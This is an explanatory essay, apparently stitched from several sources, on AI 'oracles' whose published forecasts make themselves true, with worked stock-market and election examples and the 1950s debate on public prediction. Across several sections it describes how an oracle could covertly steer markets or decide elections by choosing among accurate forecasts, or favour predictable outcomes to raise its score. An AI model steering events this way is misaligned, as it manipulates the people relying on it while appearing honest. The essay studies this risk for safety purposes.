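# Stories of oracles that steer the world through self-fulfilling forecasts

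## Oracles, forecasts and how a forecast can make itself true

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions or publishing forecasts, leaving people to act on what it tells them. The idea appeals to people who want advice from a very capable machine without giving it control. But writers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, have told stories in which an oracle steers events without lying or escaping its confinement. It publishes a forecast, and the forecast comes true because of how people react to it. In most of these stories, a quite different forecast would also have come true if the oracle had published it.

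### Why build a machine that only answers

The usual definition of an oracle, an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", comes from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that a machine with flawed goals and much greater intelligence than people would have great power over the future, and an oracle looked like one way to limit that power.

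A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains that an oracle is attractive because a machine with no limbs and no factory has fewer ways of doing harm. It should also be easier to specify. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to act on their own values, but they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper also warns that the box is not enough, since a clever oracle might talk its keepers into letting it out. The forecasting stories raise a separate difficulty, because the oracles in them can steer events with a bare number, without persuading anyone.

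Nick Bostrom coined the name, according to the wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the discussion. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) followed the 2012 paper and described a design that answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. Most of the stories date from 2019 onwards. The underlying worry is much older. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it to a debate from 1928 to 1957 among economists, sociologists and philosophers about whether anyone can publicly predict social events at all.

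### The response curve

Whether a published forecast comes true depends on how people react to it. The response curve maps each possible forecast to the outcome that would follow if it were published.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a simple example. In their toy economy, investors and customers read an oracle's forecast of a company's profit. The company then earns 70% of what it would have earned with no forecast, plus 60% of the forecast figure. Suppose it would have earned 6 with no forecast. If the oracle publishes 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. If the oracle publishes 7.8 instead, the company earns 8.88, and if it publishes 8.88, the company earns about 9.53. Repeating this moves the forecast towards 10.5, which comes true when published because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

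Here 10.5 is a self-fulfilling forecast, because publishing it makes it true. The original forecast of 6 is self-defeating. It would have been right if kept secret, but publication made it wrong. The only forecast that comes true when published is 75% above what the company would have earned if the oracle had published nothing, so it is a poor guide to how the business was doing beforehand.

If *p* is the forecast and *f*(*p*) is what happens after its publication, a self-fulfilling forecast is a *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. Mathematicians call such a *p* a fixed point of *f*. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) count a forecast that can affect the outcome as honest if it is a fixed point, because readers can then rely on it.

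A response curve can have one fixed point, several, or none. The table gives three cases in which the oracle forecasts the probability of an event. Each column shows the probability that results from publishing the forecast on the left, and bold type marks the forecasts that come true.

| Forecast published | A concert sells out | A startup succeeds | A road jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | **0.10** | 0.90 |
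| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | **0.50** | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | **0.80** | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | **0.90** | 0.20 |

The concert and the road are made-up cases. In the concert case, a high forecast makes some people hurry to buy tickets, and the chance of selling out is 0.25 plus half the forecast. Raising the forecast by 0.1 therefore raises that chance by only 0.05. Oesterheld and colleagues note that when people's reaction shrinks every difference between forecasts in this way, exactly one forecast is self-fulfilling.

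The startup example comes from Heitzig, and the figures follow from his formula. A founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors also see the answer. A high forecast attracts money and effort, and a low one drives them away. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. The 0.8 forecast is unstable because, near that value, the chance of success changes by more than the forecast does, so a forecast slightly below 0.8 leads to a chance of success that is lower still.

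In the road example, all the drivers stay at home if the forecast probability of traffic is 0.5 or more, and all set out if it is lower. No forecast can be self-fulfilling here, because the drivers' response switches suddenly at 0.5, so a low forecast leads to traffic and a high one prevents it. Economists proved in 1954 that there is always at least one self-fulfilling probability forecast when the response curve has no such jump.

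### True, and true when everybody knows it

Suppose that without a forecast, the drivers would set out and the road would jam nine times in ten. A forecast of 0.9 is then correct if the drivers never hear it, but badly wrong if it is read out on the radio. "This forecast is true" and "this forecast is true even when everyone knows it" are different claims, and a question put to an oracle in ordinary language rarely makes clear which one the questioner wants.

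In Greek myth, Laius, king of Thebes, hears from an oracle that his son will kill him, so he has the baby abandoned. The child, Oedipus, survives and grows up with a couple he believes are his parents. When he hears that he will kill his father and marry his mother, he runs away from the couple, and on the road he kills a stranger who turns out to be Laius. The prophecy comes true through their efforts to escape it. The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts.

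The myth differs from the AI stories in that fate has fixed a single ending for Laius, and the oracle only reports it. The startup has three possible endings, any of which the oracle could report correctly.

### When several forecasts would be accurate

If the oracle publishes a 0.1 chance of success, the founder's company will very probably fail, and if it publishes 0.9, the company will very probably succeed. Both forecasts are accurate. Requiring accuracy rules out 0.5, because publishing it would make the actual chance 0.42, but it doesn't determine whether the oracle should publish 0.1 or 0.9. That choice has to depend on something else, which will also largely determine whether the company survives. All the stories share this puzzle.

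This weakens the original case for oracles, which was that the libertarians and the communists were supposed to agree on what a safe oracle does because they all want accurate answers. If several accurate answers lead to different worlds, they can disagree again. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein make a similar point about the natural remedy of having the oracle pick whichever forecast is better for humanity. That requires specifying "better", which is the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive system called Scientist AI, acknowledges that a predictor could in effect be free to choose which self-fulfilling prophecy to give.

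Finer grading can break the tie between self-fulfilling forecasts. Forecasters are often graded by a proper scoring rule, under which honest probabilities score best, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Rubi and Johannes imagine two self-fulfilling forecasts, one giving A an 80% chance and B 20%, the other giving A 30% and B 70%. An oracle that maximises its expected score would publish the first because the outcome is then more certain, whether or not A is a good thing. Under the quadratic rule, a standard proper scoring rule, the expected score of a self-fulfilling forecast is the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 0.68 for the first and 0.58 for the second. An oracle that simply reports its honest estimate has no preference between the two and would need some other tiebreaker.

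In the startup example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the highest score at 0.82, while 0.8 scores 0.68. An oracle that maximizes its score would therefore be indifferent between near-certain failure and near-certain success, and an accident of its construction, perhaps one as small as its starting guess, would decide between them. If the oracle starts at 0.4, calculates the probability of success that would result from publishing that forecast, and repeats the calculation with each result, it moves to 0.31, 0.23 and 0.17, and ends at 0.1. If it starts at 0.85, it rises gradually to 0.9.

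Heitzig would take the choice away from the oracle by having it report a range, under a rule set in advance. One version of his rule must include every self-fulfilling forecast, and for the startup it gives everything from 0.10 to 0.90. That is fair to all three answers but of little use to the founder. A narrower version starts from what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, which he sets at 0.4. The resulting range includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modelling decision, so a human designer now makes the choice, and makes it openly.

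In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of labour for Scientist AI. The predictor estimates what would follow from each possible publication. Separate code then selects among the forecasts that would remain accurate once published, using explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, the code can publish a forecast that comes close. For the jamming road that would be 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.3.

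### Five questions to ask of each story

The stories differ in their assumptions, and a conclusion that follows in one may fail in the next. Five questions bring the differences out.

1. Who reads the forecast? If nobody does, the response curve is flat, and the single correct forecast is the ordinary one. The founder's forecast matters because her investors see it and control money she needs. A forecast seen only by people who cannot affect the event is harmless in this respect, however wrong it may be.

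2. How far do the readers trust it? Small changes here have large effects. In the profit example, keep the 70% and let the weight on the forecast vary. At a weight of 30% the self-fulfilling forecast is 6, the same as the company would have earned in silence. At 60% it is 10.5, at 90% it is 42, and at 100% no forecast comes true, because the profit always outruns it. Evidence on real readers is thin. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played five rounds of a game in which they took either one box or two, and after each round they saw what an AI had predicted. The AI never changed its policy. Where it kept predicting two boxes, people adapted and its accuracy rose significantly; where it kept predicting one, accuracy stayed about level. That is a self-fulfilling forecast in the laboratory, though perhaps not a pure case of trust.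 In the standard version of this game, a prediction of two boxes means that the main box is empty, which gives a player who has spotted the pattern a good reason to take both.

3. How many forecasts would come true? With only one, the oracle has no choice to make, although the one may lie far from what would have happened in silence. With several, the puzzle of selection arises. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where an oracle can turn an unlikely possibility into a likely one just by naming it. The oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

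4. Does the predictor model its own influence? Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every effect of its forecast when it chooses the forecast. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, so it finds only one right answer and has nothing to select. The price is error. Asked about the road, a consequence-blind oracle that pictures the drivers as they would behave in silence publishes 0.9, and the true chance drops to 0.2.

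5. How did it learn? Offline training uses a fixed record of past outcomes that the system's forecasts could not affect. Online training uses outcomes that occur after the system's forecasts are published, so a forecast that made itself true earns a good mark. Offline training sounds like the safe option, and Bengio and colleagues build on it: their predictor learns from fixed data, and what happens after its release never feeds back into the same training run. But Rubi and Johannes point out that a historical record leaves the fourth question open. It contains no case in which the oracle's own forecast moved events. One oracle may have learned to forecast the world as it will be after publication, and another the world as it would be in silence. Both fit the record equally well, and nobody can tell them apart by their marks until people start reading the answers.

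## The trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market

The stock market is an obvious place for self-fulfilling forecasts, because share prices depend directly on what buyers and sellers expect. Rubi and Johannes open their post with people asking a highly trusted oracle where the market is heading. If it predicts a rise, people buy and push prices up, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and push prices down. The oracle looks accurate either way, but one answer makes investors richer and the other makes them poorer. Rubi and Johannes fear an oracle that systematically picks between the two answers to achieve some goal, whereas a consequence-blind oracle would not recognize that it had this choice.

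They add a smaller example from real life. Prediction markets are websites where people bet on future events and the going price serves as a probability. Some of these bets have been about whether a named person would find a romantic or research partner. People can take a high probability as a sign that the person is desirable and a low one as a sign of a hidden flaw. Someone thinking of getting in touch may act on the number and so help decide the bet.

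This example needs much less trust than the stock market story. One reader who decides not to write may be enough to settle the question, whereas a stock index only moves when a lot of money moves. The forecast's effect is also harder to check. A stock market oracle could build up a record by publishing a forecast every month, but the question about the partner resolves only once. A person who stays single after a forecast of 20% can't show that a forecast of 60% would have changed anything. A low forecast might even have the opposite effect, if it made somebody sympathetic. Rubi and Johannes offer the example as a possibility and give no data on it.

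### How much trust the story needs

The claim that either answer would turn out right is easy to test with made-up numbers. Suppose the market would rise 2% over the coming month if the oracle published nothing. The oracle forecasts the whole month's move, measured from the price just before publication. Investors trust it so much that its forecast gets 90% of the weight in what happens next, and everything else gets 10%:

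actual move = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × forecast

If the oracle forecasts +2%, the market moves by 0.2 + 1.8 = 2%, so the forecast comes true. If it forecasts −10%, the market moves by 0.2 − 9 = −8.8%. Prices crash, but by 1.2 points less than forecast. Every forecast misses by a tenth of its distance from +2%, so +2% is the only one that comes exactly true. On these assumptions the story fails as told, even though the market moves 0.9 points for each point the forecast changes.

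A miss of 1.2 points is small, though, and share prices move for many reasons. If that noise has a standard deviation of 4 points a month, an average miss of 1.2 points would take about 45 monthly forecasts, or nearly four years, to stand out clearly. An oracle that maximized its accuracy would still publish +2%, but people who judged it by its record would have little reason to complain about a forecast of −10%.

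A bad forecaster also looks more accurate the more investors trust it. A forecast that would be 12 points off if nobody listened is only 1.2 points off once investors give it 90% of the weight. A good record after the oracle becomes famous is therefore weak evidence that it knows anything about the companies.

In real markets, some investors buy shares with borrowed money, and their lenders make them sell when prices fall far enough. In this example, forced selling takes a further 1.2 points off the market once the fall passes 5%. After a forecast of −10%, ordinary selling brings the market to −8.8%, and forced selling then takes it to exactly −10%. The forecast of +2% still comes true because it never sets off the forced selling, so the oracle now has two accurate forecasts, 12 points apart.

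The dividing line between them is at about −5.8%. If the oracle starts from −5% and works out what would follow, it gets −4.3%, and repeating the calculation takes it up to +2%. If it starts from −6%, it gets −6.4%, then −6.76%, and ends at −10%.

The amount of forced selling needed to create a second accurate forecast depends heavily on trust in the oracle. The middle columns of the table show results without forced selling. The last column gives the smallest amount of forced selling that would make some forecast of a crash come exactly true.

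| Weight on the forecast | Actual move after a forecast of −10% | Miss, in points | Forced selling needed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.0% | 6.0 | more than 7 |
| 0.7 | −6.4% | 3.6 | more than 3 |
| 0.9 | −8.8% | 1.2 | more than 0.78 |
| 0.99 | −9.88% | 0.12 | more than 0.07 |

So the story works only with near-total trust in the oracle or some mechanism that amplifies falls. With a weight of 1, every forecast comes true without any such mechanism, but with a weight of 0.5, forced selling alone would have to push the market down more than 7 points, which would itself be a crash.

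Markets do have amplifiers. Rubi and Johannes mention the flash crash, in which trading programs amplified a sudden fall in American share prices in 2010, and asset bubbles, which people can create without machines. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, point to August 2024, when Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% in a day after a modest change in interest rates. They model a market in which many investors use AI systems that make similar errors and whose predictions affect the values they predict. Using American investment managers' filings from 2013 to 2024, they calculate that these two effects would make the worst losses 18% to 54% larger.

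The amplification is far stronger in the worked example, where, at a weight of 0.9, each extra point of forced selling lowers the self-fulfilling crash forecast by ten points. Meng and Chen's estimates don't support anything close to a tenfold effect, but the comparison is rough. They estimated feedback from how long prices stay away from underlying values, and did not observe investors reacting to a forecast.

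If the oracle has two accurate forecasts and maximises its score, it chooses the one with the less noisy outcome. Crashes are usually noisy, so it would usually choose +2%. But if the exchange stopped all trading for the month once prices were down 10%, the fall would end at exactly that figure, and a crash would be easier to forecast than a quiet month. Rubi and Johannes worry more broadly about this incentive to make the world predictable.

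### Traders who move first

The worked example assumes that investors follow the forecast they hear. In practice they are trying to make money from one another, which can keep a forecast from coming true.

Suppose the oracle announces that shares will end the month 10% below their present price, and everybody believes it. Nobody will then pay the present price, so the whole fall comes within minutes. The forecast is still right, measured from the price before publication. But if the oracle had forecast a 10% fall *after* its answer came out, investors would sell at once until prices had dropped 10%, and the forecast would be wrong because no further fall would follow. With complete trust, the only forecast of later movement that can come true is roughly "no change", so whether the stock market story works depends on how the question is worded.

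Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have raised a related objection to the idea of beating the market with a very good forecaster. They argue that the first firm to own one would make a lot of money, but the easy profits would disappear once its rivals got their own. Competition would limit what each firm gains from its forecasts, but the forecasts would still move prices, and would do so sooner.

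Some investors would also bet against the oracle. In the first version of the example, the forecast of −10% makes shares fall 8.8%, when they would otherwise have gained 2%. Anyone who buys at the bottom makes nearly 12% if the price recovers to where it would have been without the forecast. Such buyers make it hard for any forecast to keep 90% of the weight. But they need cash when others are forced to sell, and the nerve to bet against a forecaster with an excellent record.

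The American investor Warren Buffett, nicknamed the Oracle of Omaha, is a human parallel. When people learn that his company has bought a share, many of them buy it too, and the price goes up. Suppose he buys at $30 and the news takes the price to $33. It may still make sense to follow him, since he probably expected a gain of more than 10% when he chose that share over all the others. But if he has misjudged the business, his forecast will fulfil itself only until disappointing profits bring the price back down. The startup founder who can't raise money is worse off, because her company may fail before anyone discovers that the forecast was too gloomy. A stock market forecast does comparable lasting harm only if low share prices damage the companies themselves, for instance by making it harder for them to borrow.

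A gloomy forecast can also slowly make itself false by improving the investment it warns against. Suppose Buffett warns investors off private equity funds, which buy companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange. Investors pull out, and stakes in the funds lose value, as he predicted. But the funds have less money to invest, so they make only their most promising investments. If a fund has ten possible investments of equal size that would return 20%, 18%, 16% and so on down to 2%, buying all ten earns 11% on average. With half the money, it buys the best five and earns 16%.

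This argument assumes that the funds can tell good investments from bad ones. It would be very hard to confirm from market data, because so many other things affect returns. It also weakens if the same oracle keeps giving such warnings, because investors will learn to buy while others are selling, and both the fall and the recovery will shrink.

### When a public forecast helps people coordinate

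A forecast that changes what people do can be useful to them. *Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018) studies systems that forecast how crowded a road or a cafeteria will be. People use the forecast to choose when to go, and their choices determine how crowded it gets. As with the jamming road, a forecast that ignores its own effect can turn out wrong.

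Geiger and colleagues proved that if such a forecast is perfect, people's choices form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could expect to do better by choosing differently, given what they know and what everyone else is doing. The proof assumes that everyone trusts the forecast and makes the best choice in light of it, that nobody knows more about the other users than the public information reveals, and that one person's choice doesn't affect the part of the outcome that matters to that person. The last assumption is reasonable for a single diner but less so for a large investment fund. They also tried one of their forecasting methods in a real cafeteria, with positive results.

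Self-fulfilling forecasts may not always be a form of manipulation. If investors are selling only because each fears that the others will sell, a trusted forecast of a calm month could stop the panic, and most of them would be grateful.

But the theorem also applies to the crash. When prices are about to fall 10%, selling early makes sense, so a panic can also be an equilibrium. Geiger and colleagues also prove a converse. If each person would do strictly worse by choosing differently, the outcome has a matching self-fulfilling forecast. A market that could settle into either calm or panic may therefore have an accurate forecast for each, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the better one. They note that an equilibrium can be bad for the group as a whole.

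Cafeterias are also an easier case than stock markets. Diners gain by avoiding the crowd, so their reactions tend to spread it out. In a panic, investors gain by selling before everybody else does, and their selling makes prices fall further.

### How far people trust AI forecasters in 2026

The oracle in the story is very accurate, and almost everyone acts on the forecasts it publishes. AI systems have come much closer to matching its accuracy than to attracting as large a following.

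A superforecaster is a person with an exceptional record at forecasting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and has to extrapolate from those, which weakens the comparison.

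Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the people and the newer systems have never answered the same questions, so claims that AI has overtaken superforecasters are still hypotheses. He writes for Good Judgment, which owns the Superforecaster trademark and has an interest in the answer, but the institute has confirmed to him that the questions don't overlap.

Other contests give people and machines the same questions, although the people are not necessarily Hatch's superforecasters. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal tournament of the forecasting site Metaculus for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals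 led by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, which is well within what chance could produce. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

There is less evidence that AI can forecast share prices in particular. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes meeting a startup founder who said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes him but admits the result could be luck.

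A company that can beat the market has a strong reason to keep its forecasts secret, because publishing them would move prices before it had finished trading. A business would therefore probably not choose to run a public stock market oracle like the one in the story. The forecasts are more likely to reach the market through paying customers. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting startup Preseen says that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. A co-founder of its competitor Mantic thinks AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, since some of his customers use it when they trade.

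Private forecasts could still produce something like the story if many funds bought them from the same few suppliers and traded the same way. Forecasts from different suppliers may also agree. When Alexander asked two competing systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, he got 7% and 8.8%. But a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, so the systems may have agreed only because both were right.

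So far, the public pays little attention to AI forecasts. Alexander asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which his own movement is working for. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%, but he kept his hopes because he thought the question was outside what such systems are good at. He admits that this looks bad in an essay about other people's failure to listen. He also expects people to accept a precise probability more readily from a machine than from a human expert, so the public may come to trust AI forecasts later. These are one writer's impressions, and they don't provide a measured weight to replace the 0.9.

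Present systems may also lack a skill needed for deliberate steering. To choose between a rise and a crash, an oracle has to predict what would happen if it published each forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best people. An oracle without this skill might still hit on a self-fulfilling forecast by accident.

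### A scenario that moved prices in February 2026

Writing about the future can move share prices even when it has no record of accuracy. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the small research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as if in June 2028. In it, AI has put masses of office workers out of work, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38% from its peak. The preface described the piece as "a scenario, not a prediction".

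The next day, Bloomberg's *Software, Payment Shares Sink After Citrini Post on AI Risks* reported that shares in four companies, including DoorDash and American Express, had dropped by more than 8%. Uber, Visa, Mastercard and others that the piece named fell by at least 3%. The wider market fell much less. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* reported that the S&P 500 was down 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%.

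The piece was probably not the only cause. City AM also pointed to new American tariffs and to a tool for work on an old programming language, which the AI company Anthropic released the same day and after which IBM's shares lost 13.2%. Investors had also been selling shares in software companies for weeks because they feared AI. The companies that Citrini named fell more sharply, which suggests that the piece had some effect of its own. But Citrini had picked them because they looked vulnerable to AI, so the same fears might have lowered their share prices anyway. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called the dip perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

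The case shows that readers don't need to trust a text very much to trade on it. The index lost 1% that day, far less than 90% trust would have produced. Investors who fully believed in a collapse on Citrini's scale would have sold straight away, without waiting for 2028. People also responded to the piece, whereas nobody answers the oracle's forecast in the stock market story. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that Citadel Securities, one of the largest trading firms on Wall Street, had published a rebuttal that same week. Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, responded that his industry would have to adapt. If it does, that part of the scenario will be less likely to come true.

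## The forecast that decides an election

Share prices can recover from a mistaken forecast, but an election settles who governs for years. Writers on AI alignment usually mention elections only in passing, as an obvious setting for self-fulfilling forecasts, so the example below uses made-up figures.

In a race between candidates A and B, 49% of voters would choose A and 51% would choose B if nobody published a forecast. But some voters like to back a winner, so whoever leads in the published forecast takes 3 points from the other. If an oracle forecasts 52% for A, A gains 3 points and gets 52%. If it forecasts 46%, B gains the 3 points and A gets 46%. Either forecast would come true, so the oracle decides who wins by choosing which one to publish. A pollster who honestly published 49% would be wrong, because B would lead in that forecast and A would end up with 46%.

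Political scientists call this a bandwagon effect. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* links it to people's tendency to conform to the majority, and notes that election coverage focuses on who is ahead. Voters who know little about the candidates may also take a lead in the polls as a sign that other people have found something good in the front-runner.

The oracle has a choice only because the race is close. If A started at 45%, a forecast of victory would raise A's share to 48%, and A would still lose. For a forecast of either candidate's victory to come true, the reaction must be larger than the trailing candidate's distance from 50%, which is 1 point for a candidate at 49% and 5 points for one at 45%.

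Some voters may prefer to help the underdog. Suppose that whoever trails in the forecast gains the 3 points. Then no forecast of A's share can match the result. Any forecast above 50% gives A 46%, any forecast below 50% gives A 52%, and a forecast of exactly 50% leaves A on 49% because nobody is trailing.

### When a true public forecast exists

Two papers from 1954 argued against the view that social scientists could never make correct public predictions. Some scholars had drawn that conclusion from the underdog case. If a forecaster allows for voters' reaction and publishes a corrected figure, they reasoned, voters will react to the new figure and make it wrong too.

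Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) used a commodity's price as their example in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Suppliers decide what to do partly based on the price they expect, and a published forecast changes that expectation. Herbert Simon's paper from the same year dealt with election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that both papers assume a fixed response curve. A true public forecast must exist if the outcome has upper and lower limits and the curve is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

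The sketch shows why, using an exaggerated underdog effect. The horizontal axis is the published forecast for A, and the vertical axis is A's actual vote, both in per cent. The circles are the response curve, and the slanted line shows where the vote equals the forecast.

```
 100 |                    /
     |                  /
     |o               /
     |  o o         /
     |      o o   /
     |          X
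     |        /   o o
     |      /         o o
     |    /               o
     |  /
   0 |/____________________
      0                  100
```

The curve starts on or above the slanted line because a forecast of 0% can't be too high, and it ends on or below the line because a forecast of 100% can't be too low. A curve drawn without lifting the pen must therefore meet the line, here at the X, and the forecast at that point is true. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem by the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also covers forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the shares of five parties.

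In the underdog example, the curve stays at 52% until the forecast reaches 50% and then drops to 46%, so it jumps over the line where the result equals the forecast. A more gradual reaction makes a true forecast possible again. Suppose the trailing candidate gains only a third of a point for every point by which the forecast falls short of 50%, up to a maximum of 3. A forecast of 49.25% for A is then right, because it is 0.75 points short of 50% and so raises A's support by 0.25 points, from 49% to 49.25%.

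The theorem holds even when the forecaster can't find the answer by trial and error. Suppose voters react nine times as strongly, giving the trailing candidate 3 points for each point of shortfall, still with a maximum of 3. A forecast of 49.75% would come true. But a forecaster who starts at 49% and publishes each result as the next forecast gets 52%, then 46%, then 52% again, and never reaches 49.75%. So the endless corrections that worried the sceptics can happen even when a true forecast exists.

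Continuity guarantees a true forecast, but one can exist without it. The original bandwagon example has a jump at 50% and two true forecasts. Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes Grunberg and Modigliani as saying that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also thought the real world normally satisfies these conditions.

If they were right about that, the election story becomes harder to tell. If the bandwagon effect also grows gradually, so that the leader gains a third of a point for each forecast point above 50%, up to 3, the only true forecast is 48.5% for A, and B wins. A forecast of 52% would gain A only two thirds of a point, which isn't enough to win. The oracle regains its choice only if voters react strongly to a small predicted lead. A forecast of 51% for A would have to gain A 2 points to come true, and a forecast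 of 52% would have to gain A 3. That is plausible if voters notice only the name of the expected winner, but much less plausible if they pay attention to the margin.

### Objections to the proof

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have treated votes as a continuous quantity, because each person votes for either A or B. Barrow's *In short* (1998), a letter to the Times Higher Education Supplement, repeated the argument that Brouwer's theorem can't apply to discrete choices. Barrow was answering the economist Steven Durlauf, who had written in a review that this criticism of Simon missed the point.

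Both sides have a case. In an electorate of 1,000 people, with the same gradual underdog effect and results rounded to whole votes, the true forecast of 49.25% would be 492.5 votes, which is impossible. If the oracle forecasts 492 votes for A, the result is 493, and if it forecasts 493, the result is 492. No forecast is exactly right, so Aubert and Barrow are correct about the theorem. But the oracle can come within one vote, and a forecast of 49%, rounded to the nearest whole per cent, would come true.

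Rounding to whole votes adds little error as long as voters differ in what it takes to change their minds. One may switch when A is 1 point behind and another only when A is 5 points behind, and across millions of people the total changes almost smoothly. The error can be much larger when a large group switches at the same threshold. In the first underdog example, everyone who reacts does so when the forecast crosses 50%, so even the best available forecast misses by much more than one vote.

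Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. He thought the proof redundant as well, because experience had already shown that a published election forecast can come true. But if voters ignored the forecast, its success does not show that a forecaster can be right when voters react.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) takes the first complaint further and argues that the main difficulty in Simon's proof is sociological rather than mathematical. Nobody can draw a response curve unless people's reactions follow a rule that doesn't change while the forecaster works it out. Palacio-Vera adds that the forecaster must know the whole rule, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find a true public forecast even when one exists. Simon replied to his critics in the same 1982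 issue of the journal Inquiry and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

A correct public forecast is harder to guarantee when the future is uncertain. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy with an uncertain future. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

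### Which true forecast gets published

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon asked whether a public forecast could ever be correct. One true forecast is enough to show that it could, and their proofs give no way to choose when there are several. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events lie in private prediction, which means working out what will happen when nobody announces a forecast.

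The bandwagon election doesn't fit that conclusion. An outsider could know every voter's intentions and exactly how each would react to a forecast, and still be unable to predict the winner without knowing which figure the oracle would publish.

Palacio-Vera studies an extreme version of this. He calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". When everyone is a tracker, any outcome within a range can sustain itself, and people's expectations determine which one occurs. A forecaster everyone fully believes can make any of these outcomes happen by announcing it, though nobody could have predicted beforehand which it would be. With a large enough share of hermits, the group eventually settles at a level that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

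In his model, the forecaster's power over trackers depends on complete belief. A forecaster might announce that seven eighths of the group will cooperate while knowing that only half that many will. The public forecast is then wrong, but the private forecast of seven sixteenths is right. The election story requires less trust, because most voters have already decided and only a small group has to follow the forecast.

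Election forecasters often publish each candidate's chance of winning. As in the stock market story, an oracle that maximises its score on such forecasts favours the more predictable result. Suppose the result in the original bandwagon example varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 2 points. With no forecast, A would have a 31% chance of winning. If the oracle makes A the favourite, A's expected share rises to 52% and A's chance of winning rises to 84%. If it makes B the favourite, A's chance falls to 2%. Forecasts of 84% and 2% are both self-fulfilling.

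Under the quadratic scoring rule, the 84% forecast has an expected score of 0.73 and the 2% forecast has 0.96, so the oracle would choose B, who was ahead anyway. But suppose B's supporters are more easily swayed than A's, so that A would gain 5 points as the favourite and B only 1.5. The two self-fulfilling forecasts would then give A a 98% or an 11% chance of winning, with expected scores of 0.96 and 0.81. The oracle would choose the 98% forecast, and A would almost certainly win despite having been behind.

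This assumes that all voters read the same oracle. Suppose instead that ten forecasters are equally popular and each voter follows one of them. If one forecaster predicts a win for A and the other nine predict a win for B, A loses 2.4 points and ends up with 46.6%, so the lone forecaster is wrong. A would win only if at least seven of the ten favoured A. But if all ten predicted the same winner, they would be right whichever candidate they chose, so a single source could still decide the election if they all took their figures from it.

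### How far polls move votes

A 3-point gain is a lot to expect from a forecast. To bring A from 49% to 52%, about one in seventeen of B's supporters would have to switch sides. If none switched, about one in nine would have to stay at home instead. Getting A just past 50% would take about one in fifty switching or one in twenty-five staying at home.

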